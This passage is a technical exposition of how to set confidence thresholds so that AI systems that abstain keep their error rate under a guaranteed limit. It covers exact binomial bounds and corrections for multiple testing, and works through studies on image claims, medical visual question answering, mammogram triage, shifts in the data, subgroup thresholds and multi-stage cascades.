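A threshold can meet an error limit on labelled data by luck and then exceed it in use. To guarantee the limit, a method therefore requires the observed error rate to fall below it by a margin. With a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the chosen threshold keeps selective risk at or below 5% on new data of the same kind for at least 95% of the calibration sets a developer might draw. If no threshold passes, the system does not answer any questions.

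Like any risk limit, this one applies to the average over accepted answers, not to each answer. The error rate in a small batch can still exceed the limit by chance. If the true risk is 4%, 100 accepted answers have about a one in five chance of containing more than five errors.

### How many accepted answers a guarantee needs

Suppose a developer fixes the threshold in advance, checks $n$ independent accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true selective risk were 5%, the chance of this would be $0.95^n$, and it would be smaller still for a higher risk. To rule out a risk above 5% with 95% confidence, the developer needs

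$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4,$$

so 59 accepted answers are enough. A 1% limit takes 299. At 20% coverage, 59 accepted answers come from about 295 questions, although with a fixed threshold only the accepted ones need labels.

If there are $k$ errors, the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the risk $U$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have probability $\delta$:

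$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}U^j(1-U)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The threshold passes if $U$ is at or below the limit. With $\delta = 0.05$, the required numbers of accepted answers are as follows.

| Errors found | Answers needed for a 5% limit | Answers needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 |

Even with 336 answers, the observed error rate has to be about 3% to support a 5% limit.

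These numbers are for a single threshold. A developer who tests 20 thresholds has 20 chances to approve an unsafe one by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed failure probability by the number of thresholds, so each test uses $\delta = 0.0025$ instead of 0.05. With no errors, the 5% limit then requires 117 accepted answers and the 1% limit requires 597. These requirements grow with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, so testing 100 thresholds raises them only to 149 and 757.

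Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method for neural networks applies the binomial bound at each step of a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds. With 1,000 labelled examples, the search takes about ten steps, and the method corrects for testing that many thresholds. On ImageNet photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a guaranteed error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% confidence, at almost 60% coverage. They counted a classification as correct if the right label was among the top five.

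Learn then Test, a more general procedure by Angelopoulos and colleagues, starts by assuming that each candidate threshold is unsafe. The developer may use a threshold only if they can reject that assumption using labelled data, after correcting for the number of tests. The procedure doesn't require risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises, which is useful because the risk-coverage curve can go up and down.

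Learn then Test also allows a developer to avoid the correction by testing thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first failure. But one unlucky failure ends the search. The order also can't start with the strictest thresholds, because they accept too few answers to pass.

### Looking again before abstaining

A guarantee can greatly reduce coverage, so it may be worth gathering more evidence before withholding an answer. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for single claims about an image, such as "there is a kite". The score for a claim is the average log-likelihood of its tokens given the image, minus the same average given a black image. If the claim depends on what the image shows, replacing the image with a black one should make the claim much less likely.

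When a claim's score on the full photo is borderline, the system also scores the claim on five zoomed-in crops and keeps the highest score. In one example, a claim about a kite scored 0.08 on the full photo and 1.30 on a crop that contained the kite.

A crop can also raise the score of a false claim, so a threshold set on the original scores is no longer safe. Xu and colleagues therefore set the threshold on the scores after the second look. They also fix the borderline range in advance, because if it depended on the calibration scores, the system would treat calibration claims differently from new ones.

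The study tests 17 thresholds, evenly spaced from −4 to 4, using the exact binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction and 90% overall confidence. The main experiment uses 3,000 images with one claim each and an old VLM, LLaVA-1.5. The researchers repeatedly split the claims at random, using half to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

| Method | Coverage at 5% limit | At 10% | At 20% | Tests that exceeded the limit |
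|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second look, guaranteed | 14% | 23% | 28% | none |
| Second look at borderline claims, guaranteed | 6% | 32% | 42% | none |
| Second look, search not corrected | 32% | 43% | 52% | 11% to 21% |
| Second look, old threshold | 47% | 60% | 80% | all |

The second look improves guaranteed coverage at the two looser limits but lowers it at 5%, because the search covers 119 combinations of threshold and borderline range instead of 17 thresholds alone. Even with no errors, meeting a 5% limit then requires 139 accepted claims instead of 101. When Xu and colleagues applied the correction for 119 combinations without the second look, coverage at 5% fell from 14% to 4%.

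The method in the third row covers more claims because it tries every calibration score as a threshold without correcting for the search. Its error rate exceeded the limit in more than 10% of tests at each of the three limits, so a developer can't treat its result as a guarantee.

The method also worked on claims that LLaVA-1.5 made in its own captions, 20.6% of which were false. At a 10% error limit, the second look raised guaranteed coverage from 24% to 34%. The researchers considered only object mentions and sampled one per caption to keep the claims independent. The guarantee therefore applies to a randomly chosen object mention, not to every statement in a caption.

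Blacking out the image doesn't help check left-right claims such as "the ball is left of the person", because both objects are present whichever side the ball is on. Comparing the photo with its mirror image raised the AUROC for such claims from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning photos upside down to check "above" and "below" didn't work at all, probably because the model had been trained on few upside-down scenes.

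### Retraining the score or setting the threshold

A hospital with a few hundred labelled questions can use them all to set a threshold, or use some to retrain the confidence score first. Retraining can improve how the score ranks answers, but it leaves fewer labels for the guarantee. In the medical VQA study described earlier, Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared these options using Learn then Test with 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence. They tested nine confidence scores on three datasets without retraining, then retrained two of the probes.

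The table shows the share of answers the researchers could accept under a guaranteed 20% error limit, using one threshold for all five VLMs. BICR is a probe they originally trained on everyday photographs. For the retraining column, they used half of the labels to train a new probe and half to set its threshold.

| Dataset and labelled questions | BICR, threshold only | BICR, retrained | Best untrained score, threshold only |
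|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% | 11.3% |
| GMAI-MMBench, 2,500 | 0.4% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| PATH-VQA, 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% | 0% |

For a single strong model, however, using the labels only to set the threshold was sometimes better than also retraining the probe. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, Qwen3-VL-8B could accept 48.7% of answers with the original BICR probe but only 5.1% after retraining. The original probe already ranked this model's answers well, so the labels were more useful for guaranteeing the error limit. With 1,000 labels, retraining allowed more answers to be accepted, at 64.9% compared with 54.1%.

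How the labels are split between training and threshold-setting also matters. With 500 SLAKE labels and one threshold for all the models, an even split gave a usable threshold in two of five random draws of the labels. Using a quarter of the labels for retraining and the rest for the threshold succeeded in four of the five. A developer can compare several splits, but should choose among them on data that the final guarantee won't use.

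With the guaranteed thresholds, single models exceeded 20% error on the test questions in only one of 210 cases, by 0.3 percentage points. Thresholds that met the limit on the labelled questions without a margin failed about half the time.

No score could support a 5% error limit in any of the main comparisons. Under the study's bound and correction, a single model would need at least 168 accepted answers without an error. That is about a third of the 500 questions left for setting the threshold after an even split of 1,000 labels. Given these models' accuracy, few scores could select that many answers without including an error.

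### Dismissing mammograms without review

A bound can also apply to cases that a system removes from human review. In the breast-screening study described earlier, Shafie and colleagues used an image classifier, not a VLM, to dismiss examinations that it scored as unlikely to show cancer. During training, the method repeatedly recalculates a provisional dismissal threshold $\tau$. It adds a penalty of $\max(0, \tau + m - p)$ for each cancer image with score $p$, where $m$ is a safety margin. This pushes up the scores of cancer images near or below the threshold.

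The researchers then chose a final threshold on 20% of the examinations, aiming to keep at least 98% of cancers in review. They used the other 80% to calculate an exact binomial bound, at 99% confidence, on the cancer rate among dismissed examinations. NLBS is a Canadian screening dataset, and RSNA combines examinations from the United States and Australia.

| Test | Examinations dismissed | Bound on cancer rate among them | Cancers dismissed (calculated from the bound) |
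|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on NLBS | 19.7% | 0.70% | 1 of 119 |
| Trained and tested on RSNA | 14.3% | 1.06% | 6 of 389 |
| Trained on RSNA, tested on NLBS | 13.0% | 1.06% | 1 of 119 |

Recalculating the threshold during training let the system dismiss more examinations at the same target. With a fixed training threshold, it dismissed 15.5% of NLBS examinations and 9.9% of RSNA examinations.

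How much protection a 0.70% bound gives depends on how common cancer is. In these datasets, 2.5% and 4.1% of examinations involved cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening found only 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, so dismissing examinations at random could produce a cancer rate below 0.70% among those dismissed. The share of all cancers that the system dismisses is more informative. On NLBS, this share was less than 1%, but with only 119 cancers, the same kind of bound allows a true share of up to about 5.5%.

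In the first two tests, the predictions came from five models trained on different parts of the data. The bound describes their pooled performance, so a hospital would have to test the one model it installed. The third test is closer to real use because it used a single model, trained entirely on RSNA. Shafie and colleagues reset that model's threshold using about 1,200 labelled NLBS examinations, so the result shows that a model can work on a second population after recalibration, but not that the original threshold would work there.

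### When new data are not of the same kind

The binomial bound assumes that errors are independent. Suppose each photo has five questions and the model gets all five right or all five wrong. The 59 correct answers that seem to support a 5% limit then come from about 12 photos. Twelve independent photos would show no errors 54% of the time even if the true risk were exactly 5%, so the test would offer little protection. This is an extreme case of the correlation that the design effect measures.

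One remedy is to use a single randomly chosen question per photo or patient, as Xu and colleagues did with claims. This is simple but wastes labels. With 2,000 questions about 400 photos, the developer keeps only 400. If the system accepts 60% of them, the 240 accepted answers are too few to support a 1% error limit, even if none are wrong.

The other remedy is to calculate an error rate for each group and bound the average of those rates. This uses every label, but the number of groups still limits the precision. On SLAKE, Khanmohammadi and colleagues had 180 images. When they treated each image as one group, the lowest bound they could get with the original BICR probe was 22.1%, just above their 20% limit.

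A limit on the average error rate across groups also gives a photo with one accepted answer the same weight as a photo with nine. If the system makes more mistakes on photos that attract many questions, the error rate over all accepted answers can exceed the limit even when the average over photos is below it.

More labels from the old population can't correct for a change in population. In the brain MRI study, moving from patients to healthy volunteers reversed the relation between confidence and correctness. A threshold sometimes still works after a change, as it did for the overall error rate when the NExT-QA model was given fewer frames. But a developer can't count on this, and SIEVES doesn't claim to control error on new benchmarks.

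Changing the prompt can have the same effect. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using a text-only model, Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice science questions with a 10% error limit. With the original prompt, 7.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the threshold stayed the same, the error rate rose to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. More formal wording made little difference.

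A new model version can also change the scores, even if it is more accurate, so the developer has to check the threshold again on newly labelled answers. Checking the old threshold takes fewer labels than choosing a new one, because there is no search over thresholds to correct for. For a 5% error limit, 59 accepted answers without an error are enough. If the old threshold fails, the developer needs a new one and another set of newly labelled answers to test it.

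Each check also has its own chance of being wrong. If a developer checks a new version every month at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound fails during a year can reach about 46%, assuming the checks are independent. A developer who wants 95% confidence for the whole year needs a higher confidence level for each monthly check.

### When the average hides a subgroup

Suppose a system accepts 900 answers about sharp photos, of which 1% are wrong, and 100 about blurred photos, of which 30% are wrong. Its selective risk is 3.9%, so it can meet a 5% limit even though people who send blurred photos get a wrong answer almost a third of the time. If blurred photos rise to 20% of accepted answers, the selective risk rises to 6.8% with no change in the model.

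Raising the threshold doesn't always help the group with more errors. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found on five image and text datasets that abstaining more often could widen accuracy gaps between groups. Accuracy even fell for some groups, which can happen when the model is more confident in its wrong answers about a group than in its right ones.

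Salem and colleagues address the problem by setting separate thresholds for specific groups of questions, such as easy, medium and hard ones, and for broader groups. The system first compares its confidence in an answer with the threshold for the question's most specific group. If its confidence is too low, or that group has no threshold, the system tries the next broader group.

The broader threshold applies only to questions left unanswered under the thresholds for specific groups. These questions tend to be harder, so the method uses only them to set the broader threshold. An exact guarantee requires separate calibration data for each level. The default version reuses the data to keep coverage higher, so its guarantee is only approximate.

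With five groups in the hierarchy and an overall confidence of 95%, each group's test uses a failure probability of 1%. A group with no errors then needs 44 accepted answers, instead of 29, to meet a 10% limit. This can reduce coverage substantially. The next table shows results for two text-only models under a 10% limit, with the same mix of questions in calibration and testing.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Tests above 10% error, one threshold | Tests above 10% error, group thresholds |
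|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |

When hard questions became more common at test time, Qwen3-4B with a single threshold exceeded 10% error in 47% of tests. A simpler version of the group thresholds, with no correction for the number of groups, reduced this to zero. The researchers had defined difficulty by Qwen3-4B's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the failure. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% of tests and the group thresholds in 2%.

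Even without any shift, the single threshold failed 11% of the time, when it should fail at most 5% of the time. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a loose bound with few calibration examples, but a loose bound should make the method more cautious. A likelier explanation is that they searched 100 thresholds without correcting for the search. Random variation in the test sets may also have contributed. Their group method corrects for the number of groups but not for the thresholds searched within each, so its formal guarantee is weaker than they claim. With both corrections, a group would need 88 accepted answers without an error.

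These results show that separate thresholds can protect against a change in the mix of easy and hard questions, but not how well they would protect patient groups or people with poor cameras. To set a threshold for each of those groups, the developer has to know who belongs to it and have enough labeled examples from it. On a harder benchmark, the models answered almost no questions under the same 10% limit.

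### Dividing an error limit among cascade stages

Any stage of a cascade can accept a wrong answer. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a total error limit among the stages of a text-only cascade, counting each stage's accepted errors as a share of all questions. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, it adds 2 percentage points to the total error rate, although its selective risk is 20%. At most one stage accepts each question, so the shares add up to the error rate of the whole system.

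The developer gives stage $k$ a limit $\alpha_k$, with the limits adding up to the total, and fixes all the thresholds. Each stage then has its own test set of $n_k$ questions, which all go through the cascade. If the stage accepts $m_k$ wrong answers, it passes when

$$\frac{m_k + 1}{n_k + 1} \le \alpha_k.$$

With a total limit of 5% divided equally among three stages, a stage tested on 318 questions can accept at most four wrong answers. If any stage fails, the system switches to a fallback that the developer chose beforehand. Unlike a single test of the whole cascade, the separate tests also show which stage needs attention.

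This guarantee is weaker than the binomial one because it limits only the average error over possible test sets. A single stage with a 5% limit could pass with 14 errors in 318 questions, whereas the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence would allow at most nine. The average also counts every failed test as zero error, so an unsafe cascade can satisfy the guarantee if it passes only occasionally.

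If no stage accepts a question, the system still returns its most confident answer, but mistakes in these fallback answers don't count towards the limit either. Sun and colleagues tested a variant without a guarantee on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Wrong answers that a stage accepted made up 9.3% of questions, but 13.3% of the final answers were wrong.

The main results use a total limit of 45%, which is too loose for most applications. On 300 MMLU questions, the cascade with stage limits got 83.3% right and a cascade with one overall limit got 82.0%, a difference of four questions. The middle model alone got 85.0% right and cost about 15% less than the cascade with stage limits.
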